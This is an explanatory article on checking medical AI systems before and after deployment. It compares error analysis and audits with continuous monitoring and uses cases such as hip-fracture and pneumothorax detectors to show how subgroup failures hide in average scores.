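# Quality assurance for AI systems in high-stakes use: error analysis and continuous monitoring compared

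## What does quality assurance of a deployed AI system check?

Quality assurance checks whether an AI system does its job well enough to rely on, both before and throughout its use. It matters most where a wrong output can do serious harm, as in medicine, banking and road transport. Most of the published evidence comes from medicine, where a typical system takes in patient data, such as an x-ray or blood results, and returns a score for how likely a disease is.

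Developers usually summarize the quality of a deployed AI system with a headline metric, a single number such as accuracy that covers a whole set of test cases. A system with an excellent headline metric can still fail in important ways. It may go wrong on one kind of case from the start, or it may work well at first and get worse when the patients, equipment or software change.

People look for such failures in two main ways. Error analysis is the structured study of a system's individual errors to find their patterns, causes and consequences. Continuous monitoring is the repeated measurement of a system in use, with an investigation triggered when a measurement crosses a set limit. Both rely on the same few measures.

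### The basic measures

Take an invented system that checks hip x-rays for fractures, and run it on 1,000 x-rays, of which 100 show a fracture.

| | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System reports a fracture | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| System reports none | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real fractures that the system flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of fracture-free x-rays that it clears, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 945 out of 1,000, or 94.5%, so the overall error rate is 5.5%. Accuracy is a poor guide when a condition is rare, because a program that answered "no fracture" every time would be 90% accurate on these x-rays and miss every fracture. A doctor facing an alarm also needs to know the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are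 correct, which here is 90 out of 135, or two thirds.

The system gives each case a score and answers yes if the score is above a threshold, called the operating point. A lower threshold catches more fractures but raises more false alarms, so the right choice depends on how bad each mistake is. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10% for ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each one that a cancer patient needs. In test data from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the model missed 20 cancers and raised 164 false alarms at this threshold. Its accuracy was only 79%, because accuracy gives a missed cancer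 and a false alarm the same weight.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The invented x-ray set contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.95 would mean that the system puts 85,500 of them in the right order. The AUC measures only how well the scores order the cases. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, even though no woman would then reach the 10% threshold for recommending extensive surgery.

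Calibration, which the AUC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the event happens. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, an educational resource from the US medical regulator, gives the example of a model that assigns 100 patients a 20% probability of breast cancer. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 of them should turn out to have it. ADNEX ranked the 894 women well, with an AUC of 0.91, but 23% more of them had malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities, accuracy at the 10% threshold fell, so anyone tracking only accuracy would have mistaken the improvement for a fault.

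All of these measures require ground truth, the accepted correct answer for each case, which can be slow to get. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested a system that detects hip fractures. They determined which patients had a fracture by combining x-ray reports, later CT and MRI scans, and surgical records. Follow-up lasted at least six months, but an emergency department has to act on the x-ray long before then.

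### How a group disappears into an average

The overall error rate is a weighted average of the error rates in the groups that make up the cases:

$$E = \sum_g s_g \, e_g$$

where $s_g$ is the share of all cases that belong to group $g$ and $e_g$ is the error rate within that group. Splitting the 1,000 x-rays by whether there is a fracture gives 0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 5% = 5.5%, as before. Any other split gives the same total, provided each x-ray belongs to exactly one group, and the total alone cannot tell anyone which split would be worth looking at.

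Suppose that ten of the 1,000 x-rays come from patients with Paget's disease, a disorder that leaves bones enlarged and misshapen, and that the system gets five of those ten wrong. This group adds only half a percentage point (1% of cases × a 50% error rate) to the overall error rate of 5.5%. If the developers brought the error rate for Paget's patients down to the rate for everyone else, the overall rate would fall to about 5.05%. With 1,000 test cases, the statistical margin on the overall rate is about 1.4 points either way, so neither the fault nor its repair would show up in it. Yet for Paget's patients, the system is no more accurate than a coin toss, and if all five errors are missed fractures, 1% of the x-rays account for half of all the fractures that the system misses.

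A subgroup is a set of cases that share a property, like the Paget's x-rays. Machine-learning papers also call it a slice or stratum. When the test data have no label for the property, the subgroup is hidden, and nobody computes its error rate.

### What each approach takes in and produces

Error analysis starts from a fixed collection of cases, with the system's output, the ground truth and whatever else is known about each one. It produces a list of failure modes, ideally with an error rate, a probable cause and a likely harm for each. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) defines a failure mode as a tendency to malfunction under certain conditions, whereas an error may happen only once. It also counts a right answer reached for the wrong reason as an error. For example, a system that recognises skin cancer by the surgeon's ink marks may be correct on every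 test image that has marks but fail on patients without them.

Much of this work consists of a specialist reviewing cases. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes a method it calls error auditing, in which a person searches the outputs for patterns, such as a wrong answer that keeps recurring on one recognisable type of image. The search is not exhaustive and can miss an important group. An error audit is a planned and documented exercise that combines this review of individual errors with risk analysis and subgroup tests. Both developers and the hospital that uses the system can carry one out. The developer can use the findings to change the system, while the hospital usually can only decide which patients the system is used for and what staff should double-check. Liu and colleagues recommend doing this work before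 deployment, partly because it provides a baseline for measuring later performance, and repeating it afterwards.

Continuous monitoring tracks live inputs, the system's outputs, what users did with them, and outcomes as they become known. It produces a series of measurements over time and occasionally an alarm. Some of it can start without ground truth, because a change in the inputs (data drift) may be visible before anyone knows the right answers. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes separate statistical tests for a change in the data and for a loss of performance. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes a split in which developers track drift and stability while the organisations that adopt a product monitor safety in their own workflows. However, Dolin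 and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment, and they describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

Error analysis and continuous monitoring overlap. A hospital can repeat an audit every year, and a monitor can track subgroups separately. PACS-AI, an open platform for running imaging AI inside hospitals, is built to monitor subgroups. According to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), each model on it carries a label with performance and calibration by age, sex, race or ethnicity and scanning protocol, and a feedback loop then tracks performance gaps and calibration drift. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), Mui, Sittig and colleagues propose error analysis of live failures, modelled on the meetings where hospital doctors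 review cases that went badly. Reviewers classify each failure or near-miss by its trigger, the mechanism that produced the risk, the consequence for care and the remedy. Two clinicians who tried the scheme independently agreed on all 20 classifications, but they had only five illustrative cases, far too few to tell how well it would work across hospitals.

The approaches differ in what they compare. Error analysis compares cases with one another, while monitoring compares the current system with the same system earlier or with a fixed standard.

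### Failures from the first day and failures that appear later

The formula for the average makes the consequence easy to see once the shares and error rates can vary with time:

$$E(t) = \sum_g s_g(t) \, e_g(t)$$

A failure is present from the first day if a group's error rate starts high and stays high. Such a failure doesn't change the overall rate, which in the invented example is 5.5% in both the first month and the twentieth. A monitor that uses the first few months as its baseline will therefore count the Paget's errors as part of normal operation.

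The real hip-fracture system had a fault of this sort. In a test on 400 x-rays, it reached an AUC of 0.994, against 0.969 for five radiologists. But Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited the system before any patient depended on it and found a higher error rate on abnormal bones, including those with Paget's disease. Monitoring the overall error rate would have been unlikely to reveal this fault unless someone had already thought to track abnormal bones separately.

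A failure that appears later comes from a change in one of the two terms. The error rate within a group can rise, for instance because a hospital buys a new scanner or the developer updates the software. The shares can also shift. The FDA glossary mentions changes in patient demographics, disease trends and how staff collect data. Even a thorough audit has no data on changes that happen after it is completed.

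Some failures belong partly to both kinds. Suppose a bone clinic opens next door and Paget's patients go from 1% of the x-rays to 10%, while the error rate in each group stays the same. The overall error rate rises to 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 5.05%, or about 9.5%, and a monitor would probably raise an alarm. The system has always had this fault, but it now affects a larger share of the x-rays. Staff would know at once where to look if they had an audit on file, but would otherwise have to begin an error analysis under pressure.

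The distinction also depends on where the comparison starts. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran the Adelaide-trained hip system on 81 x-rays from Stanford, the AUC remained high at 0.980, but the operating point shifted substantially, so the threshold chosen in Adelaide produced a different balance of missed fractures and false alarms. This would be a failure from the first day for a hospital in Stanford's position, but a change for a developer following the product from site to site.

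### The NIST survey of monitoring practice

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, surveyed the state of monitoring for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issued the result in March 2026 as report AI 800-4. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for specialists from federal agencies, one for outside experts, and a larger one with 157 attendees. They also reviewed 87 papers, having begun with 23 and followed the citations. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop remarks into six categories of monitoring, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers into the same six:

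- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended;
- operational: whether the infrastructure delivers a consistent service;
- human factors: how people and the system interact, including the quality and transparency of what users get;
- security: whether the system withstands attack and misuse;
- compliance: whether it meets laws, standards and other rules;
- large-scale impacts: its wider effects on people.

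Rao and colleagues' main finding is that good practice, validated methods and even a common terminology are still immature. On functionality, workshop participants seemed less concerned about what to measure than how to measure it. They lacked reliable ground truth and wanted agreed baselines and thresholds for deciding when a deviation calls for action. One said it was unclear what the plan is after an anomaly is found. Human factors made up a larger share of workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. Participants also asked how monitoring differs from an audit and whether "continuous" monitoring is literally continuous.

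These findings come from practitioners' accounts and papers published up to June 2025, and mainly concern generative AI. They are good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but they do not show how well any given method works, because Rao and colleagues did not test any.

The choice between error analysis and continuous monitoring arises mainly in two of the six categories, functionality and human factors. It also arises in compliance where the law requires measurement, while server outages, attacks and effects on society mostly require other tools. Functionality and human factors are hard to separate. For example, a doctor who acts on a correct warning may prevent the predicted event, and the warning will then look like a false alarm in the records.

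## How can a high average score hide a group of failures?

A single label in a test set usually covers cases that differ from one another. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers tumours of different density in different parts of the lung, and a system may recognise some of them much better than others. Luke Oakden-Rayner, Jared Dunnmon, Gustavo Carneiro and Christopher Ré called this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, a 2019 preprint that they extended for a conference in 2020. Other researchers had already reported scores for known subgroups, but this paper examined how to find unlabelled ones and what makes a system fail on them.

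Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues were most worried by the example of pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around a lung that can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an x-ray. The researchers tested a reproduction of CheXNet, a well-known research system, on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest x-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients whose doctors had already found and treated the problem. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, so the patients who most needed the system to detect it were among the 20% without a drain. In 2022, another team reported the same pattern in CheXNet on a separate set of patients,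 in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*.

### Three ways of finding hidden subgroups

To find such failures, experts can decide in advance which subgroups matter and label every test case accordingly, which the 2020 paper calls schema completion. This protects only against failures that the experts thought of. Labelling every case is also slow, and a new treatment or disease can make the list of subgroups out of date.

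The team used this method on two collections of medical images. For the Adelaide hip-fracture system described above, a radiologist labelled 643 fractures by location and appearance. For MURA, a collection of bone and joint x-rays that radiologists had marked only as normal or abnormal, a radiologist added labels for fractures, metal implants and degenerative joint disease. The table compares the results with those for pneumothorax.

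| Test set | Measure | All cases | A strong subgroup | A weak subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide hip fractures | Sensitivity | 98.1% | 99.7% (fractures just below the hip's neck) | 90.0% (subtle fractures) |
| MURA | AUC | 0.91 | 0.98 (metal implants) | 0.76 (degenerative joint disease) |
| CXR-14 pneumothorax | AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 (chest drain) | 0.77 (no chest drain) |

In the hip system, the gap was statistically significant for sensitivity at the operating point but not for AUC, so a reviewer comparing only AUCs would have missed it.

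The researchers also used CIFAR-100, which contains 60,000 everyday photographs in 20 broad classes, each divided into five narrower ones. They trained a system on the broad labels only, then scored it on each narrow class. The worst narrow class could fall more than 30 percentage points below the average for its broad class. To test whether chance could explain this, they shuffled the narrow labels at random within each broad class and rescored the system. The variance between groups fell by 66% on average, so about a third of it would have appeared in random groups too.

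The pneumothorax finding came from error auditing, described earlier. A radiologist reviewing wrong answers noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain, then labelled the whole test set for drains to measure the effect. Error auditing takes less work than labelling every possible subgroup, but a rare subgroup may produce too few errors for anyone to notice a pattern.

The remaining method is clustering, in which software groups cases that look alike to the system and a person examines the groups with many errors. It worked well for pneumothorax, where 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had chest drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On MURA, it failed to separate degenerative joint disease, which made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other.

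### Why a system fails on some subgroups

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues name four conditions that make failure more likely: a rare subgroup, poor labels, subtle features and a misleading correlate.

A system can perform worse on a rare subgroup because training adjusts the system to reduce its total error, and a rare subgroup contributes little to that total. Removing 75% of the dolphin photographs from the CIFAR-100 training data reduced accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. Removing the same share of mountain photographs cut accuracy on mountains from 90% to 71%.

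A system trained on wrong labels can learn the wrong rule for the cases that carry them. Replacing a quarter of the labels in a narrow class with random ones lowered accuracy by 5 points on dolphins and 17 on mountains, but by no more than 5 points on either broad class. This can also happen in practice, as in the x-ray dataset MURA, whose labels come from radiologists' daily work and may leave out findings that make no difference to treatment. The label "abnormal" was present on 92% of the x-rays with fractures but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. Degenerative disease had the lowest AUC of the three labelled abnormalities even though it was the most common, so a system can perform badly on a subgroup that isn't rare.

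A system can remove much of its error by learning only the obvious features, which are easier to learn than subtle ones. On an x-ray, for example, metal is bright white, whereas a subtle hip fracture may be a faint line.

A misleading correlate is a feature that often appears alongside the right answer without being part of it, such as a chest drain in a patient with a pneumothorax. If most pneumothoraces in a test set have drains, a system that has learned to look for drains will do well on those cases and poorly on the rest. This shortcut can also look like a difference in performance between men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found a significant gap in pneumothorax detection between the sexes, but the gap was no longer significant once the data were balanced for drains. Comparing results by sex alone would not have shown that drains contributed to the gap.

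These conditions often occur together. Pneumothoraces without a drain were rarer in CXR-14, and small untreated ones are also hard to see. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues accept that this may have widened the gap. Only the experiments on photographs changed one condition at a time, so the medical results are better evidence of which subgroups a model fails on than of why it fails.

### A pneumothorax system without the gap

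A later test found that a system can avoid the drain problem. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) evaluated Annalise CXR, a commercial system trained to recognise 124 findings on chest x-rays, on 2,557 examinations from Australia and the United States. Three chest radiologists established the ground truth, with access to each patient's earlier and later images and any CT reports.

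The test set contained 166 examinations with a simple pneumothorax and 49 with a tension pneumothorax, in which the trapped air pushes the heart and nearby organs to one side. For each type, the researchers looked at four subgroups: patients without a drain, patients without air under the skin, patients without fractures or removed ribs, and patients who were not upright. They ran a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that a subgroup's score is not worse than the overall score by more than a chosen margin; failing to find a difference is not enough. They set the margin at 0.05 of AUC.

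All eight subgroups passed. For simple pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 without a drain, and the adjusted 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.002 to 0.011. The AUC fell most for patients who were not upright, from 0.981 to 0.968, with an interval from −0.030 to 0.001. For tension pneumothorax, every AUC was at least 0.995. Two of its subgroups scored slightly better than the whole, which the researchers attributed to the small number of cases. The CheXNet reproduction would have failed the same test, because its AUC without a drain was 0.10 below its overall AUC.

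The two systems differ most obviously in their training labels. Annalise CXR had to report drains and pneumothoraces as separate findings, so training penalised it for confusing them. Seah and colleagues think this made it resilient, and point out that the subgroup with the largest fall was the only one without a label in training. They also acknowledge that a pneumothorax is harder to see when the patient is lying down. They did not compare the system with an otherwise identical one trained on fewer labels, so its resilience may have come from something else, such as its high overall accuracy.

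Annalise.ai, the developer, funded the test, and nine of the eleven authors worked for it or were on secondment to it. Oakden-Rayner was also an author and declared no competing interest. The test x-rays came from the same population as the training data, which makes good results more likely than with x-rays from a new hospital.

The choice of measure and subgroups matters as well. An overall AUC of 0.981 means the system puts 1.9% of pairs in the wrong order. A fall of almost 0.05 would still pass, even though it would raise that share to nearly 6.9%, more than three times as high. The researchers compared AUCs, not sensitivities at the operating point, where the hip-fracture gap had appeared. They also did not test small pneumothoraces as a subgroup.

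The size of the pneumothorax made a large difference to the sensitivity of another commercial product, Fujifilm's CXR-AID. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested it at the University of Tokyo Hospital on x-rays of patients lying down, with CT scans as ground truth. They found no sign of the drain problem, since 45% of the pneumothoraces it detected and 42% of those it missed had a drain. But its sensitivity was 97.4% for pneumothoraces more than 35 mm deep and only 44.9% for smaller ones, so the overall sensitivity of 61.0% describes neither group well. Missing the smaller ones is less dangerous, because doctors can often manage them without a drain.

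### How many cases does a subgroup test need?

A subgroup contains fewer cases than the whole test set, so chance has a larger effect on its score. A 95% confidence interval shows how large. The method behind it produces a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. One common version, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

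where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of cases and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

In the invented hip example, the system got five of ten x-rays from Paget's patients wrong, so the interval for its error rate runs from 24% to 76%. This shows that the system does worse on these patients than on everyone else, for whom its error rate is about 5%, but not how much worse. Even if it had got all ten right, the interval would have reached 28%, so ten correct answers are far too few to show that a subgroup is safe.

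Measuring sensitivity takes even more data, because only x-rays with a fracture count towards it. Measuring a sensitivity of around 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 fractures. If 1% of x-rays come from Paget's patients and 10% of those show a fracture, a hospital would have to collect about 140,000 x-rays to find that many.

Testing many subgroups creates the opposite problem, false findings. At the usual 5% significance level, a test of a subgroup with no real gap has a 5% chance of reporting one. With $m$ independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is

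$$1 - 0.95^m$$

which is 34% for eight tests and 64% for twenty. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so Seah and colleagues, with eight tests, required a level of 0.05/8 = 0.00625. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. Either correction makes it harder to detect a real gap, especially in a small subgroup, which is a good reason to choose a few important subgroups before looking at the results.

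A pattern found by reading errors also needs checking on new cases, because any set of errors will contain some patterns by chance. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues measured the drain effect on the same test set that had suggested it. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because the gap was large (0.94 versus 0.77) and another team also saw the effect in other patients.

Combining attributes quickly leaves few cases in each group. Five yes-or-no attributes produce 32 combinations, and ten produce 1,024. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, wanted equal numbers of x-rays from CXR-14 for every combination of sex, age band and finding. They had to drop pneumonia because the whole collection had only five positive cases in men aged 80 or over, and they merged the two oldest age bands. *ClinicalBench* (2026),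 a test of question answering over hospital records, had only 43 patients, with at most 26 in any demographic group. The paper reports comparisons between the groups but describes them as "severely underpowered", meaning that they could reveal only very large differences.

### Subgroup gaps in systems of 2025 and 2026

Recent tests still find large gaps, although none covers a representative sample of the products in use. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) tested eight foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. The models reached AUCs between 0.87 and 0.96 for pneumothorax with only a simple classifier added. A subgroup analysis showed that, like earlier models, they were using chest tubes as a shortcut. In the test data, 74% of the x-rays with a pneumothorax showed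 a tube, compared with 11% of the others.

Gaps between recorded groups can also understate how unevenly a system performs. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a system to recognise an enlarged heart and tested it on 22,281 chest x-rays. Its sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, race and other diagnoses, but from 10% to 98% across 15 groups found by software. Part of that wider spread arises because the software used the system's own predictions to form the groups. A group made up mostly of positive predictions is bound to have high sensitivity and many false alarms. Only one of the 15 groups differed significantly from the rest on AUC, which does not depend on a decision threshold.

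Kale and Bajwa tested five open models that answer questions about images in words. They asked about seven findings, using 432 positive and 432 negative x-rays for each finding. Two models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, missed all 432 pneumothoraces, often with a fluent explanation of why the lung looked normal. With that many cases, the Wilson interval for their sensitivity has an upper limit of only 0.9%. Both models also missed all 432 pneumothoraces in a second collection, in which radiologists had outlined each one. After correcting for 16 tests, Kale and Bajwa found no gap by sex or age.

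However, these two models had an overall accuracy of only 53% and 52%, where guessing would give 50%, so their averages were already low enough to raise concern. MedGemma, the most accurate of the five at 70%, is a better example of a misleading average. It recognised 95% of cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but also reported it in 68% of the x-rays without it. All five models were small, so the results do not show how the strongest commercial models would perform.

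Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's widely used consumer health tool in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 cases, presented each in 16 variants and asked how urgently the patient needed care. About 81% of the 960 answers were acceptable. But for emergencies with a single correct answer, the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department in 33 of 64 answers (52%).

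Those 64 answers came from only four written cases about two conditions. The tool underestimated the urgency in 28 of 32 answers about an asthma attack, but in only 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. It never underestimated the urgency in a further 128 answers about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. Including those answers would bring the rate for emergencies to 17%. The results are good evidence of a problem with that asthma case, but weak evidence about emergencies in general. Treating the 64 answers as independent would also make the confidence interval too narrow, because answers to variants of one case tend to be right or wrong together.

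The format of the questions can affect the results as much as the choice of cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 cases to six leading models of early 2026, though not to ChatGPT Health itself. On the four emergency cases, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of answers with the original exam-style format. With the cases reworded as a patient might write them, the rate was 21% when the models had to answer with a letter and 50% when they could answer freely. Every free answer that counted as a failure recommended same-day care, which the scoring scale placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. Accuracy over all 60 cases stayed between 79% and 84% in these three formats, even though the measured failure rate on the emergency cases tripled from the first format to the last.

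## How is an error audit carried out?

The main medical form of the error audit grew out of a procedure called SMACTR, named after its five steps: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, designed SMACTR for companies that want to examine their own AI products before launch. They borrowed from aerospace, finance and medical devices, where auditors expect design decisions to be documented. Besides accuracy, their auditors check whether a product meets the company's declared ethical principles.

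### The five steps of SMACTR

Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two invented products: a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, and a tool for screening cases of possible child abuse.

In the **scoping** stage, the auditors establish what the system is for and whom it could harm. The product team gives them its requirements document and a statement of its principles. The auditors then write an ethical review of the proposed use and a social impact assessment, which lists possible harms and rates their severity. They barely examine the system itself at this stage.

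**Mapping** establishes who built which part and how the parts fit together. The auditors chart the people involved and interview engineers and managers, because a choice that makes sense to one team can cause trouble when combined with another team's choices. They also start a list of possible failures, which later determines what they test. A false alarm from the child-abuse tool may break up a family, and a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. The photo booth's camera may never fire for some people, including those with autism and those from cultures where people smile less readily.

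**Artifact collection** means gathering the documents the auditors need. The auditors keep a checklist, and the product team provides model cards and datasheets. A model card describes how a model was built, what it is for and how well it works for different groups. A datasheet describes how a dataset was collected and what it contains. For instance, the datasheet for the smile detector's photographs shows that 78% of the people in them are 45 or younger, which is a reason to test the system on older faces. If a document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or make the product team write it.

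During **testing**, the auditors try to make the system fail. They give it inputs chosen to trigger the failures on their list, then draw up a risk chart that rates each failure as high, medium or low based on its likelihood and severity.

In the **reflection** step, the auditors compare the test results with the expectations from the first step, then write a plan with the engineers for fixing the problems. The documents from all the steps go into a design history file, an idea from the medical-device industry, which the auditors condense into a summary report. In the invented examples, the company retrains the smile detector on more varied faces, makes the automatic trigger optional and goes ahead with the product. It may delay or cancel the child-abuse tool.

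Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models that companies usually keep from outsiders. But they share their employer's interests, and Raji and colleagues warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. Both examples in their paper are invented, so they show how the procedure would run but not how many real failures it would find.

### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues kept the five steps but concentrated on how a system could harm patients. They also divided the work between the developer and the user, typically a hospital.

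| Step | Main documents | Developer's tasks | User's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Statements of intended use and intended impact | Define the intended use; anticipate the impact | Check that local use matches the intended use; define the impact wanted |
| Mapping | Maps of the system and the clinical pathway; ranked list of risks | List risks known from earlier evidence and the training data | List risks known from published evidence and from local care |
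| Artifact collection | Audit checklist, data flow diagram, model summary, earlier evaluations | Supply datasheets for training and test data | Supply a datasheet for data from live use |
| Testing | Results of the error review and subgroup tests | Review errors and test subgroups; run adversarial tests | Review errors and test subgroups; run adversarial tests if possible |
| Reflection | Audit summary report | Retrain the model, move its threshold, or change the workflow or intended use | Add human oversight, limit use or withdraw the system |

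The intended use is what the developer says the system does, and the law requires this statement for medical devices. The intended impact is what the hospital hopes to gain. One hospital might buy a fracture detector to shorten the wait for surgery and another to save on CT scans, so they would count different things as failures. The auditor also names any outcome so bad that it should never happen, as surgeons do with operating on the wrong limb.

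Liu and colleagues give low priority to obtaining the complete training data. A deep learning system can make almost no errors on the cases it learned from and still do badly on new ones, so auditors learn little from its training errors. A description of the training data is more useful because it shows which groups had few training cases and are therefore obvious ones to test. Hospitals can rarely inspect a commercial model's code, but they get most of the benefit of doing so if the developer lets them run their own cases through the system.

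In the testing step, the reviewer first examines every available error, looking for recurring patterns and for single errors that no specialist would make. Subgroup tests start with properties already in the records, such as age and sex, then cover groups that specialists consider risky and any that the error review uncovered. Adversarial tests deliberately change the input or use especially difficult cases. Liu and colleagues cite a COVID-19 detector that researchers could mislead with the left and right markers on chest x-rays and the position of the patient's shoulders.

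Each remedy has drawbacks. A substantial change to the model may require the developer to return to the regulator. A hospital can stop using the system for a group of patients it serves poorly, but only if staff can recognise those patients beforehand, and the group may end up with worse care than everyone else. Liu and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on a hard stop, a minimum level of performance below which the hospital withdraws the system immediately. The hospital needs continuous monitoring to know when performance falls below that level.

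### Failure mode and effects analysis

Both procedures rank risks with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from engineering that hospitals have used since the early 1990s. A team maps a process, lists the ways in which each step could fail, and scores each failure for severity ($S$), likelihood of occurrence ($O$) and difficulty of detection ($D$), usually from 1 to 10. The usual formula multiplies the scores to give a risk priority number:

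$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

The team then deals with the highest risk priority numbers first. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (2024) gives an example for a medical AI system. A wrong prediction from a model that is not robust gets 8 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 10 for detection, because staff would be very unlikely to notice it. Its risk priority number is 8 × 3 × 10 = 240. A wrong prediction caused by a hardware failure gets only 5 × 1 × 1 = 5, because such failures are rare and easy to notice.

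The main mathematical objection is that the scores are ordinal, so they rank failures but do not measure the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, therefore call the multiplication invalid. In one of their examples, scores of 3, 8 and 8 for severity, likelihood and detection multiply to 192, as do scores of 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point increases the first product to 256 but the second only to 216.

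The choice of labels can even decide which failure ranks first. The hip-fracture auditors scored severity and likelihood from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant a failure could injure or kill someone, and a likelihood of 1 meant it would happen at most once in six months. Multiplying the two gives such a failure a score of 4, so it ranks below one with severity 2 and likelihood 3, which scores 6. If the team had labelled the top severity 10 instead of 4, the order of severities would be the same, but the potentially fatal failure would rank first with a score of 10.

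The scores are also hard to reproduce. In 2009, two teams from hospitals in the same English NHS trust separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, the teams reached different conclusions about the possible failures and their severity.

Shebl and colleagues then compared the teams' lists with three years of incident reports from the trust. They found 22 relevant incidents, and the teams had anticipated the type of incident in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem, which neither team had listed. Staff do not report every incident, and 22 is a small number, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the likelihood scores were accurate. It is better evidence that a team of experienced staff can overlook a common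 failure in its own hospital. Shebl and colleagues found the method useful for understanding a process of care, but concluded that teams need sources of information besides their own experience.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that FMEA can be incomplete and hard to reproduce, but say it is meant to start and guide critical thinking, not to establish that a system is acceptable or that the team has foreseen every risk. They describe the risk priority number as arbitrary and advise against setting a threshold for an acceptable score. They would use it only to identify the most urgent risks and as a baseline for later audits.

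This is a good answer to anyone who would treat the number as proof of safety, but it does not make the ranking reliable. Liu and colleagues suggest using the ranking to decide which subgroups are worth the cost of extra labelling, so a bad ranking could leave a high-risk subgroup untested. A team can reduce that risk by examining every potentially fatal failure, whatever its total score, and by reading past incident reports before making its list.

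### The hip-fracture audit

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues published the worked example for the medical audit in 2022. They had trained their system on 45,786 x-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The system was intended to get patients admitted and operated on sooner and to avoid unnecessary scans. Up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture need further imaging because the first x-ray is inconclusive, and only about a third of those patients have a fracture.

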